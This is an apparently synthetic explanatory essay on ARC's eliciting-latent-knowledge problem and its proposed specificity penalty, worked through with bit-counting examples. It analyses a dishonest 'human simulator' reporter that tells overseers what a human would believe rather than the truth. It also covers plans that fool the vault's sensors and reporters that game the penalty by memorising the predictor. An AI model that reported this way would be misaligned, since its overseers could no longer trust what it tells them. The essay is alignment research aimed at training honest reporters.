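# Penalising reporters that work with many predictors: a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge

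## Why is it hard to train an honest reporter?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published in December 2021 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on keeping powerful AI systems in line with what people want. They go through a series of training methods and find a case that defeats each one. One of these methods, the specificity penalty, penalises a model for working well with many different versions of the system it reports on. It addresses a problem that appears even in a simple example, a vault with a diamond in it.

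### The vault and its camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. No human knows how to work all the parts, so an AI system does it. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a model that forecasts what a camera will show next from what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. Humans rate some of these forecasts, and another model learns to predict the ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast has the highest predicted rating.

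Humans can follow some of the action sequences from beginning to end, but many are far too complicated, so humans can judge them only by the forecast video. A plan that keeps the diamond safe may produce the same video as a plan that loses the diamond and fools the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The thief doesn't have to outwit anyone, because the search selects for videos that humans rate highly, and the photograph earns a high rating.

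More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible. But they don't want to rely on cameras, because a clever enough plan might defeat every sensor at once, and because a world where people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system seems needlessly dangerous to them. Sending a guard into the vault to look has the same weakness, since a sufficiently bad plan could incapacitate the guard and forge the report.

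ARC instead looks inside the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has covered the lens, something in its computation must reflect the covered lens. The internal variables it uses to produce its forecast are its *latent state*. In ARC's more detailed version, this is a list of numbers from which the predictor generates the video. A *reporter* is a second model that reads the latent state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the reporter were trustworthy, a human could reject a plan when it answered "no", without learning how the theft worked.

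The obvious way to train an honest reporter is to start with questions that humans can answer. A weak AI operates the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and easy to see. Humans label what happened, and the reporter is trained to give the same answers. The hope is that it will still answer correctly when the plans get harder. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on and the natural way to answer may be to put that into words.

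### Two reporters with the same score

To see what else the training might produce, ARC assumes a simple picture of how the predictor and the human each reason. Each has a Bayes net, a diagram in which every node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the first variable's value affects the probabilities of the second. Once the values of some nodes are known, one can work out the probabilities of the rest, which is called inference. The predictor fills in the first part of the video and the planned actions, does inference over its other nodes, and reads off the second part of the video. The human's net has different nodes. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short post announcing the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

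Suppose the human's net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has one node for every point in space, and each node's value is whatever occupies that point.

The honest reporter is called the *direct translator*. When asked "Is the diamond in the room?", it searches the predictor's nodes for the points that hold a diamond, checks which of the human's options covers those points, sets the human's location node to that option, and answers from that node. If the diamond is in a robber's pack, it answers "no", whatever the video shows.

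The *human simulator* uses the latent state only to get the first part of the video, the actions, and the forecast of the second part. It enters these into a copy of the human's net, infers what a human viewer would infer, and gives that as its answer. When the video would mislead a human, it gives the same wrong answer the human would.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator on "Is the diamond in the room?" | Human simulator on the same question |
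|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera, then takes it | The diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the bottom row, where the camera has been hacked. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares this case with the top row. The observations are identical, so the human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator can tell them apart. A human labeller can't tell them apart either and would write "yes" for both. If the training set leaves out the hacked camera, both reporters score perfectly. If it includes the hacked camera with the human's label, the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly. ARC mostly sets labelling errors aside, arguing that there are many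 ways to reduce them and that a method which reliably favoured the direct translator on clean data would tolerate a few. But even on clean data the two reporters tie, so their scores don't determine which one training will find.

Both names are still in use. For example, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), on teaching language models to behave as they would under stronger oversight, explains the problem in terms of this pair.

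*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent paper that formalises the tie. It considers an evaluator who rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess, and it calls an agent robustly capable if the agent earns the highest reward it can however circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn, then every robustly capable agent is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour any robustly capable agent over another may still produce the simulator, though the theorem does not give the probability of this. The theorem also assumes that the human and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so the obstacle is present even where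 translation is trivial. It does not rule out a method that prefers some capable agents to others for reasons beyond their answers.

Before turning to the reporter's internals, ARC tried to use better data to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. A human operator who devises a trick knows what it did, so the operator can label cases that would fool a viewer. But a reporter can match those labels by simulating a more careful viewer, one who checks for every trick a human might have thought of. If AI assistants extend human understanding further, the reporter can simulate the best-informed human that the training budget allows. Some plans exploit something that even this human doesn't understand. ARC's example is an attack that corrupts a computer's memory through a property of transistors, under conditions that look innocuous. The direct translator would report the attack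 and the simulator would not, but no human could have supplied the label that distinguishes them.

### Builder and breaker

ARC reaches these verdicts through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, which specifies how the predictor works and how the humans who label the data reason. The builder then describes the reporter that the strategy should find in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might find instead. The builder can respond by arguing that the case is inconsistent or that training would favour the good reporter. If neither argument succeeds, the builder needs a new strategy.

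The breaker has to meet a standard too. The bad reporter must give a plainly wrong answer to a question the model understands, and the model must know the answer is wrong. Swapping the diamond for a fake and taking the original counts as theft. Replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is a borderline case, so the breaker cannot win with it.

The breaker does not have to show that the case is likely. Christiano defends this rule in *My research methodology*, where he rejects an algorithm as soon as he can tell any plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. He counts a story as plausible if it contradicts nothing he knows about the world. Thinking of one failure is quicker than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice, and he can use toy cases, because an algorithm that is supposed to work everywhere has to work in them too. The Bayes nets are toy cases of this kind.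 Nobody expects a large neural network to reason so tidily, but Christiano and colleagues see no reason why a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train. They also worry that methods that work on today's systems could fail soon after AI systems surpass humans, leaving little time to find replacements.

The rule is strict, and Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that satisfies it at only 25 to 50 per cent. Because the rule requires a strategy to work on every possible predictor, a counterexample shows only that the strategy fails on at least one. The strategy may still work on most of the predictors that people actually train, and only experiments can show whether it does.

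### Preferring simple reporters, or fast ones

Since the two reporters tie on their answers, ARC turned to *regularisers*. A regulariser is an extra term in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, and it makes training prefer some solutions among those that fit the data equally well. With a regulariser the loss becomes

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty,

where λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. When two reporters have the same answer loss, the one with the smaller penalty has the smaller total, however small λ is. So everything depends on finding a penalty that is lower for the direct translator than for the human simulator, and lower in every case the breaker can construct.

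Complexity looks like a good candidate for a penalty that favours the direct translator. The human simulator must contain the human's entire net, a procedure for inference in it, and a way of extracting the video from the latent state. The direct translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's net. Training a separate reporter for a single question can favour the translator further, because it then needs to define only one concept or a handful, while the simulator still needs almost the whole model of the human.

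The breaker answers by making the predictor bigger. Writing K for the number of bits it takes to specify something, the two costs are roughly

K(human simulator) ≈ K(human's net) + K(inference procedure) + K(extracting the video),

K(direct translator) ≈ K(definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms).

The dishonest reporter, which simulates a human, need not become more complex as the predictor's net grows, whereas the complexity of the honest reporter, which translates the predictor's knowledge, has no obvious limit. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room, and the predictor models the room as rigid bodies. More detailed predictors might model it as molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each step puts another layer between the predictor's nodes and the idea of a person, and the honest reporter's definition of a person has to span all of them. Eventually the honest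 reporter becomes more complex than the dishonest one, and the complexity penalty then pushes training towards the dishonest one. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is not very realistic and cannot continue for ever, since the physical world has finite complexity. They still think it plausible that translating the internals of existing neural networks is already quite complex.

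ARC also illustrates the argument with the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of live and dead cells that change by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The humans see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move. To answer a question about an object, the translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules by which objects behave. ARC assumes, but does not prove, that the description of those rules grows more slowly than the patterns. If so, the translator is the longer program when the objects are large enough.

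A penalty on computation time has a different advantage. The human simulator must do inference across the human's net to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator looks up something the predictor has already worked out. But the predictor's size is again a problem for the translator. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes and almost any answer depends on a large share of them, visiting them all takes a long time, however little work each one takes. In the Game of Life, for example, the translator has to match every cell of a pattern.

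A large predictor is not enough for the breaker's counterexample here, because the simulator's running time is not fixed. A simulator that does its best at inference needs more computation as the inference gets harder, while the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. This advantage may keep growing with the predictor. The breaker therefore also assumes that no training question requires hard inference. Perfect inference in a realistic world model is intractable, for example when a camera is pointed at an encrypted message. But if the predictor cannot decrypt the message, neither reporter can, so the translator gains no advantage. The translator would benefit from questions that are hard to answer from the video, easy to answer from the latent state, and possible for a human to label.

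Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever dataset full of such questions, and they consider this counterexample much weaker than the one against complexity. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outside solutions, required entrants to handle the pessimistic case, in which good enough inference in the human's net takes little computation and direct translation can take arbitrarily more. It left open that an entrant might find a way to generate hard questions. Without one, a penalty based only on the reporter's size or slowness will favour the human simulator once the predictor is big enough.

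## Why would working with many predictors count against a reporter?

ARC's specificity penalty measures how much the reporter depends on the particular predictor whose latent state it reads, whereas a penalty on size or running time measures the reporter by itself. The specificity penalty is high if the reporter would also give sensible answers when attached to many other predictors, and lowest if it would give sensible answers with only one.

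So success with many predictors counts against a reporter, even though people usually prefer models that work in many settings and, for some purposes, have good reason to prefer such reporters too. The penalty depends on how many predictors a reporter works with, not how many situations it can handle. An honest reporter should still answer correctly in every situation that its own predictor forecasts, including those with hacked cameras, but it doesn't need to make sense of another predictor's internals.

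A penalty of this kind lets training prefer some capable reporters over others, which the impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out. When the Alignment Research Center announced its prizes, it suspected that better data would not be enough, and that the loss would probably need a term that depends on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. The specificity penalty measures structure indirectly, through how the reporter would answer if it read a predictor other than its own, so nobody has to inspect the reporter's parameters. The direct translator and the human simulator no longer score equally under this test.

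### A dictionary for one predictor

ARC compares the direct translator to a dictionary that translates the nodes of the predictor's net into the nodes of the human's net. To tell whether a diamond is in the room, the translator might test whether nodes 38 and 187 hold the same value. If node 38 holds the diamond's position and node 187 holds the pedestal's, the test works, but only because of what these nodes represent in this predictor. Another predictor might store the room's temperature in node 38 and the state of the door lock in node 187. The translator would still compare the two values and give an answer, but the answer would have nothing to do with the diamond.

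Every concept that the translator handles adds dependencies like this. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, an earlier post on the same problem, gives examples of what such a dictionary has to do. An AI may represent the world as small parts that can separate, while humans think of whole objects, so the translation has to group the parts. An AI may also classify plants by a taxonomy that has no category for "tree", so the translation has to list which of its categories count as trees, and that list would be different for a predictor with a different taxonomy.

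The human simulator needs hardly any of this, since it reads only the nodes that hold the video and the planned actions. Similarly, someone can describe the pictures in a picture book whatever language it is written in, whereas a French dictionary is no help with a book in Hungarian.

The same post has a formal version, which shows exactly where the simulator's independence comes from. Let s′ be a possible course of events as the AI represents it, and s a course of events as the human represents it. Let O′(s′) be the video that s′ would produce, and O(s) the video that the human would expect from s. The honest reporter needs a map c that takes each s′ to the right s. The dishonest reporter uses an indirect map:

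c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

This is the probability a human would give each s after watching the video. Because s′ appears only inside O′(s′), any two sequences of events that produce the same video get the same answer, as with the hacked camera.

Suppose someone changes the predictor by rearranging the AI's variables with a rule σ that doesn't touch the ones holding the video, so that O′(σ(s′)) = O′(s′). Then, by the equation, c\*(σ(s′)) = c\*(s′), so all of the simulator's answers stay the same. The answers from c may change, because c reads the variables that σ has moved.

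The simulator still has to decode the video from the predictor's latent state, so it also fails with a predictor that represents the video differently. ARC therefore claims only that the human simulator works with many more predictors than the direct translator does.

The comparison also assumes that the honest reporter is a fixed dictionary. A reporter that worked out each predictor's internals afresh could report honestly on many predictors, and the penalty would count against it.

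### Turning the count into a penalty

ARC suggests adding a term like log(number of predictors that the reporter works well with) to the penalty on complexity or computation time. Writing N for that number, the loss becomes

total loss = answer loss + λ × (size or running time + log₂ N).

ARC doesn't specify the base of the logarithm or the relative weight of the two penalties. Base 2 is convenient because it gives the new term in bits, the unit of description length, so the translator's smaller term can offset some of its extra length. The reporter works with at least its own predictor, so N is at least 1 and the new term is never negative. Each doubling of N adds one bit. The term is about 20 bits for a reporter that works with a million predictors and about 40 bits for one that works with a trillion.

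For example, a predictor's latent state might have eight slots. Two hold the video, and the other six each hold a hidden yes-or-no fact: whether the diamond is on its pedestal, whether something covers the lens, whether a stranger is in the room, whether the door is open, whether the lights are on, and whether the alarm is on.

A programmer could build another predictor by storing the six facts in a different order and changing the code that writes and reads them to match. The new predictor would forecast exactly the same videos. Six facts can fill six slots in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders, which makes 720 predictors, including the original.

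The human simulator reads only the two video slots, so it works with all 720 predictors. A direct translator that answers two questions, whether the diamond is on its pedestal and whether something covers the lens, reads two particular hidden slots. It works only with predictors that put each of those facts in the right slot. The other four facts can be in any order, which leaves 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 predictors. A translator that answers questions about all six facts works with only one.

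| Reporter | Hidden facts it translates | Predictors it works with | Penalty in bits (log₂ N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 0 | 720 | 9.5 |
| Direct translator, one question | 1 | 120 | 6.9 |
| Direct translator, two questions | 2 | 24 | 4.6 |
| Direct translator, four questions | 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Direct translator, six questions | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a thief takes the diamond in full view of the camera and leaves the door open, and one of the rearranged predictors has the slots for the diamond and the door swapped. The translator fails with this predictor because it reads the slot that usually holds the diamond, finds the "yes" that means the door is open, and answers that the diamond is on its pedestal. The forecast video shows an empty pedestal, so anyone watching can see that the answer is wrong. The human simulator answers from the video, so it correctly says "no" whatever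 the order of the hidden slots.

If the thief covers the lens first, the human simulator answers "yes" with all 720 predictors. The answer is wrong every time, but it looks right to anyone watching the video, so the simulator still works with all of them in ARC's sense.

The table assumes that the translator fails whenever one of its facts is in the wrong slot. This isn't quite true of ARC's example, which tests whether two nodes are equal, because swapping the nodes doesn't change the result. A translator that relied on one such test would work with 48 of the 720 predictors, so its penalty would be 5.6 bits, still well below the simulator's 9.5.

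The gap widens as predictors get larger and the translator has to read more of their nodes. With 1,000 hidden facts and a translator that reads 100 of them, the translator's penalty is about 989 bits smaller than the simulator's. Reading many nodes increases the translator's penalty when running time is penalised, but reduces its specificity penalty, because each node it reads is another place where a different predictor could make it fail.

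### Depending on what the slots mean

A simpler idea is to reward a reporter when its answers change with the latent state, since the human simulator's answers change only with the video. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest proposed regularisers like this. ARC replied that a dishonest reporter could use the latent state as a random seed, a number that determines the outcome of a random choice. It would work out what a human would think could have happened, given the video, then use the seed to pick one of those possibilities. Its answers would change with the latent state but convey nothing about what had really happened.

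The specificity penalty deals with this reporter better. In the eight-slot example, the reporter could use all six hidden slots as its seed. Rearranging the facts would change the seed and therefore the story, but the new story would also fit the video. The reporter would work with all 720 predictors and receive the full penalty of 9.5 bits, just like the plain human simulator. It uses the values in the slots but works whatever those values mean, whereas the direct translator works only when particular slots have particular meanings.

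One reader, summarising ARC's strategies in the comments on the prize announcement, concluded that a reporter that works with other predictors is probably simulating a human. It is less safe to conclude that a reporter that works with only one predictor is an honest dictionary for it, because a dishonest reporter might also work with only one.

### What ARC left to fill in

ARC says two big problems must be solved before the idea becomes an algorithm: defining what it means for a reporter to "work well" with a predictor, and estimating how many predictors it works well with.

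A reporter works well with a predictor, in ARC's sense, if roughly the reporter's answers look plausible to a human given that predictor's forecasts. The test has to use plausibility instead of truth because a human who could check the hidden facts would not need a reporter. A reporter can work well even with a predictor that forecasts absurd videos, as long as the reporter's answers fit what the videos show.

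In the eight-slot example a reporter either works or doesn't, but in practice plausibility is a matter of degree. If the alarm is on 99 per cent of the time and the diamond is on its pedestal 99 per cent of the time, a translator that mistakes the alarm's slot for the diamond's will be right about the diamond at least 98 per cent of the time. Whether it counts as working with that predictor depends on which situations people test and how many mistakes they allow. If they test only quiet nights, the translator will seem to work with many more predictors than it should, and it will lose some of its advantage over the simulator. Scenes in which the diamond visibly disappears while the alarm stays on would expose the mistake.

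The number of predictors a reporter works with is also hard to estimate. A programmer could list 720 predictors and try the reporter on each, but the number of possible orders for 1,000 facts has 2,568 digits, far too many to list. The penalty also depends on which predictors one counts. Suppose that predictors may store the six facts in any order and may also store any of them with yes and no reversed. Each order then comes in 2⁶ = 64 versions. The human simulator works with 46,080 predictors and gets a penalty of 15.5 bits, while the two-question translator works with 384 and gets 8.6. The gap between their penalties grows from 4.9 bits to 6.9, although neither reporter has changed.

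Counting the predictors is even harder with real neural networks. They need not store each fact in its own slot, so there is no obvious list of rearrangements to start from. ARC proposes estimating the number from how hard it is to find another predictor with which the reporter is consistent.

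## How does the penalty offset the complexity of an honest reporter?

The penalty adds to a reporter's length the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. That logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick out one of those predictors, though Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that adding it may sound like a hack. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a predictor, and a reporter works with only eight predictors of that length, including the real one. Anyone who has the reporter can identify the real predictor by its place in the list of eight, which takes 3 bits because 2³ = 8. The reporter has shortened the predictor's description by 997 bits.

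In general, log₂ N is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor to someone who already has the reporter. Adding the reporter's length gives the length of a description of both models. A direct translator is long, but the joint description can still be short if the translator shortens the predictor's part enough. Christiano worked out a version of this idea earlier in 2021, before ARC proposed the specificity penalty.

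### An honest head that pays for itself

Christiano's 2021 proposal concerns one neural network with a shared body and two heads, small parts that turn the body's results into answers. The body is a world model, which corresponds to the predictor. His "intended head" is the direct translator, and his "instrumental head" is the human simulator.

The simulator is very short in this setting. The world model has to forecast what people do, so it already contains a model of humans, and the simulator only has to point to the answer that a human labeller would give. The translator has to spell out the rules that connect the world model to natural language. In Christiano's illustration, the translator takes 10,000 bits, the simulator 1,000 and the world model a trillion. W here is the length of the world model, which Christiano calls N, a letter that could be confused with the number of predictors.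 The total length is W + 10,000 with the translator and W + 1,000 with the simulator, so a plain preference for short networks favours the simulator.

Christiano wanted an honest head to save as many bits elsewhere in the network as it adds. He noticed that a network with such a head describes language twice, once in the head and once in the world model, whose simulated humans also use language. If the head's description of language could help to specify those humans, the bits saved in the world model would make up for those added by the head.

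His method specifies the network in two stages:

1. The first stage fixes both heads and half of the world model, but none of the facts about how humans answer questions. This takes W/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. The second stage fills in the other half of the world model, including the humans, on the condition that the two heads give the same answers on the training set.

The second stage is like drawing the missing half at random until the heads agree. If one in 2ᵏ of the possible halves makes the heads agree, choosing the right one from those halves takes W/2 − k bits instead of W/2, so the saving is larger when agreement is rarer.

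To estimate k, Christiano compares two ways of getting correct language by chance. A randomly chosen head has about a 1 in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ chance of using language correctly, because it takes 10,000 bits to specify one that does. The other way is to choose a random world model and see how its humans talk. If the two ways are equally likely to succeed, only 1 in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of the possible humans will agree with the translator, so k is 10,000. The total is

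(W/2 + 11,000) + (W/2 − 10,000) = W + 11,000 − 10,000 = W + 1,000,

which is the same as the length of a network with only the simulator.

A reader suggested that the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference in length between the two heads. Christiano replied that 10,000 was right, because k depends on how rarely a human would answer correctly by chance, not on the length of the simulator.

The estimate would fail if random world models were more likely to produce correct language than random heads. Christiano's deliberately silly example is a world model that simulates physics from the big bang until creatures with language evolve and take over. Such a model would often produce competent speakers, so agreement would be less surprising and save fewer bits.

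A short program could in principle exploit the same agreement without any special training method. It would store the first stage and an instruction to choose the rest so that the heads agree. But it would have to solve a hard search problem for every question. Christiano's method does the search during training instead.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up that came out of work with Christiano, divides the network more neatly and then raises several objections to the proposal. The first stage contains everything except the human, and the second stage adds the human. Agreement with the translator determines how the human uses language, so the second stage has to specify only the rest of the human. The hope is that agreement determines exactly the information that the translator contains, so that the saving in specifying the human cancels the translator's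 complexity.

Christiano thought the method could at best cancel the simulator's advantage. However demanding the training questions are, the second stage can always make the heads agree by turning the simulator into a copy of the translator. Describing that copy takes no more than about 10,000 bits, so agreement can't be rarer than about 1 in 2^10,000. The network can therefore recover at most the bits spent on the translator.

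He tried to break the tie with better labels. In a simple labelling process, one human says what happened. A more careful process uses more camera footage, more people and help from AI systems, and catches some of the simple process's mistakes. The two heads must agree on a small dataset where the simple labels are right, but the head that gives the final answers must also fit a larger dataset that includes the corrected mistakes.

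A simulator of the simple process fails on the larger dataset. A simulator of the careful process fits it, but Christiano supposes that this simulator takes 2,000 bits. The shortest network that uses it to answer has a length of W + 2,000. If the translator answers and the simple simulator serves as the other head, the length is still W + 1,000. Better labels alone could not defeat the simulator, but here simulating a better-informed human takes extra bits, while the translator's extra bits have already been offset. Christiano called the assumptions behind this comparison somewhat heroic.

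### Parameters that do double duty

The specificity penalty extends the idea from the humans in the world model to the whole predictor. Christiano and colleagues point out in their footnote that if someone already knows the human's model of the world, describing how it corresponds to the predictor's model also reveals a lot about the predictor. The translator's parameters can then do "double duty", defining the reporter and helping to define the predictor.

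Cotra explained to a reader that the human's Bayes net and its true correspondence with the predictor's net should together make it possible to reconstruct much of the predictor's net. A false correspondence, which only infers things from the video, can't do this because it discards everything the predictor worked out to predict the video.

The eight-slot predictor's six hidden facts can be in any of 720 orders, so specifying the order takes log₂ 720 ≈ 9.5 bits. A translator that answers two questions has to record which slot holds each of the two facts. There are 6 × 5 = 30 possibilities, so this takes 4.9 bits. The same translator works with 24 of the 720 predictors, so once the translator is known, specifying the predictor takes 4.6 bits instead of 9.5, a reduction equal to the 4.9 bits the translator needs.

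| Reporter | Bits to record which slots it reads | Bits still needed to specify the predictor | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Direct translator, one question | 2.6 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Direct translator, two questions | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Direct translator, four questions | 8.5 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Direct translator, six questions | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

Each bit the translator uses to find its slots is offset by a one-bit saving in the penalty. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether we count predictors that store facts with yes and no reversed. Counting them increases the two-question translator's saving by 2 bits, but the translator then needs 2 more bits to record whether each of its two facts is reversed.

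The penalty doesn't offset all of a translator's bits. The code that turns a "yes" in the diamond's slot into an English sentence is the same for all 720 predictors, so it gives no information about which one is real. Extra bits from inefficient coding aren't offset either. A translator that only tests whether two slots are equal works with 48 predictors and saves 3.9 bits. If it records the two slots in order, it uses 4.9 bits, one of which is wasted because the order makes no difference.

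### How much a translator can save

Christiano and colleagues say that the translator and predictor together might take fewer parameters than the simulator and predictor. They do not work out the parameter counts, so the derivation below is a reconstruction.

Let p be the length in bits of the shortest description of the predictor, and let r be the length of the reporter. There are 2ᵖ possible descriptions of length p, and for simplicity each one counts as a different predictor. If the reporter works with N of them, it saves

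s = p − log₂ N

bits. The joint description of the two models then has length

r + log₂ N = p + r − s.

If the translator has length t and the simulator has length h, the translator has the shorter total when t minus its saving is less than h minus the simulator's saving. The simulator works with nearly every predictor, so its saving is close to zero, and the translator needs to save more than about t − h bits.

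Two limits apply to s. It can't exceed p, because log₂ N is never negative.

The saving also can't exceed the reporter's own length by more than a constant. To see why, suppose someone writes down the reporter and then the real predictor's place in the list of predictors it works with. This takes r + log₂ N bits. A fixed program of c bits can then go through all the predictors, test each one with the reporter, and stop when it reaches the right place in the list. These r + log₂ N + c bits describe the predictor completely. Since p is the length of its shortest description,

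r + log₂ N + c ≥ p,

and therefore s ≤ r + c.

A standard result in algorithmic information theory leads to the same limit. This field measures the information in an object x by K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the information that two objects share as

I(x; y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

and explains it as the number of bits that a joint description can use for both. As *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* sets out, this quantity is symmetric up to a small error, so x contains as much information about y as y contains about x. A reporter therefore can't give more information about the predictor than the predictor gives about the reporter, and that can't be more than the whole reporter.

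Because s can't exceed p, the translator's total is at least t, even if the translator determines the predictor completely. It can therefore beat the simulator only if t is less than p + h. If all the translator's bits were offset, its total would be about p, against p + h for the simulator, so it can win by at most about h.

This advantage was not available in Christiano's 2021 proposal, where the network had to contain both the simulator and the translator to check that they agreed. The network's total complexity could be no lower than W + h, the same as for the simulator alone. In ARC's version, a human judges whether the reporter's answers look plausible, so the simulator's complexity is not added to the translator's.

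The constant c does include the human's judgement, because the program that tests predictors has to contain it. The constant is the same for every reporter, but it may be large. One way to shrink it is to follow ARC in taking the human's model as known, and to measure every length on a computer with the test built in. The constant then covers only the short program that goes through the predictors. But the simulator could also use the built-in judgement instead of storing its own, which would reduce h and therefore the translator's largest possible lead.

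### A worked example

For illustration, suppose the predictor takes 1,000,000 bits, the translator 10,000 and the simulator 1,000. Suppose the translator saves 9,500 bits and the simulator saves none.

| | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor (p) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reporter (t or h) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Total without savings | 1,010,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Saving (s) | 9,500 | 0 |
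| Total with savings | 1,000,500 | 1,001,000 |

The saving turns the simulator's 9,000-bit lead into a 500-bit lead for the translator. A saving of 9,500 bits means that the translator works with only 1 in 2⁹⁵⁰⁰ of the possible predictors.

The translator needs to save more than 9,000 bits to win, and it can save only about 10,000, so the savings must offset more than 90 per cent of its length. In general, this share must exceed 1 − h/t, which rises as the translator gets longer. If h stays at 1,000 bits, the share must exceed 99 per cent when t is 100,000 and 99.8 per cent when t is 500,000. The largest possible lead is about 1,000 bits in every case.

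This only partly helps ARC deal with large predictors. A longer translator no longer loses simply because it is longer, which was the problem with penalising complexity alone. But the longer the dictionary a reporter needs, the smaller its margin for bits that don't also describe the predictor. The bits that specify how the translator words its answers, for example, could use up the whole margin.

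The result also depends on how strictly humans judge plausibility. If a lenient test let the translator pass with 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many predictors, its saving would fall from 9,500 bits to 9,000 and the two totals would be equal. Although that factor is enormous, it corresponds to only 500 bits, a small error in a million-bit description.

A translator longer than p + h has a higher total than the simulator, even if it determines the whole predictor. If t is 1,500,000, the translator can save at most 1,000,000, so its total is at least 1,500,000, compared with 1,001,000 for the simulator. This can happen when a predictor is large but simple to describe, the case ARC uses as its counterexample.

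### Why the weight has to be 1

In their advice on how they would approach the problem in practice, Christiano and colleagues say that the weight of the count against the reporter's length must be 1. If w is the weight, the penalty is

r + w × log₂ N = r + w × (p − s).

When the weight is 1, this is the length of the joint description. Other weights don't give the length of any description, and the example shows what goes wrong when the weight is above or below 1.

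With a weight below 1, only part of the translator's saving counts. At a weight of 0.9, its saving of 9,500 bits reduces the penalty by 8,550 bits, which is too little to offset the 9,000 bits by which it is longer than the simulator.

A weight w above 1 rewards a reporter for memorising the predictor. A simulator can store a copy of m bits of the real predictor, compare them with the predictor it is reading, and give nonsense answers if they differ. It then works with only 1 in 2ᵐ predictors. Ignoring the few bits needed for the comparison, its length rises by m and log₂ N falls by m, so the penalty changes by m × (1 − w). The change is zero when w is 1, but when w is 1.1 each memorised bit lowers the penalty by a tenth of a bit, so the simulator gets the lowest penalty by memorising the entire predictor.

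| Weight on log₂ N | Translator | Simulator | Simulator that memorises the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 901,450 | **901,000** | 1,001,000 |
| 1 | **1,000,500** | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,099,550 | 1,101,000 | **1,001,000** |

The bold figure is the lowest penalty in each row. At 1.1 the memorising simulator's penalty is 98,550 bits lower than the plain translator's, although the simulator is just as dishonest as before.

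A translator can also memorise the predictor. Its own bits already narrow the predictor down by 9,500 bits, so it needs to store only the remaining 990,500. Its penalty is 1,000,500, which is 500 less than the memorising simulator's, the same lead it had at a weight of 1. Raising the weight further can't increase the lead, because any reporter can replace what is left of log₂ N with the same number of memorised bits. The higher weight only makes the result depend on whether training finds a translator that also stores a nearly complete copy of the predictor.

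In this example a weight slightly below 1 would still work, because the translator wins as long as w is greater than 9,000 ÷ 9,500, or about 0.947. But a longer translator needs a weight closer to 1. If t is 100,000 and h is 1,000, even a translator whose every bit serves two purposes needs a weight above 0.99. ARC wants a strategy that works however large the predictor becomes, and no fixed weight below 1 can do that.

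The argument determines only the relative weight of log₂ N and the reporter's length, because both are measured in bits. Christiano and colleagues leave the balance between length and running time adjustable, and λ, the weight of the whole penalty against the answer loss, must still be chosen separately.

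## How is the penalty written as a training objective?

The accounting depends on log₂ N, and nobody can find N by listing all the predictors. ARC's report ends with pseudocode that uses a search to estimate the number. The pseudocode needs a specific kind of predictor, so ARC chooses one.

### The predictor as a variational autoencoder

ARC uses a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to summarise each observation as a short list of numbers, here the latent state z, and to rebuild the observation from that list. Each training example contains the first part of the video, the planned actions, and the second part of the video. The predictor consists of three networks, and a single vector θ holds all their parameters.

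- The *prediction network* reads the first part of the video and the actions, and gives a probability distribution over z. This represents what might happen.
- The *posterior network* reads the second part of the video as well, and gives a distribution over z that represents what probably did happen.
- The *observation network* reads z and gives a distribution over the second part of the video.

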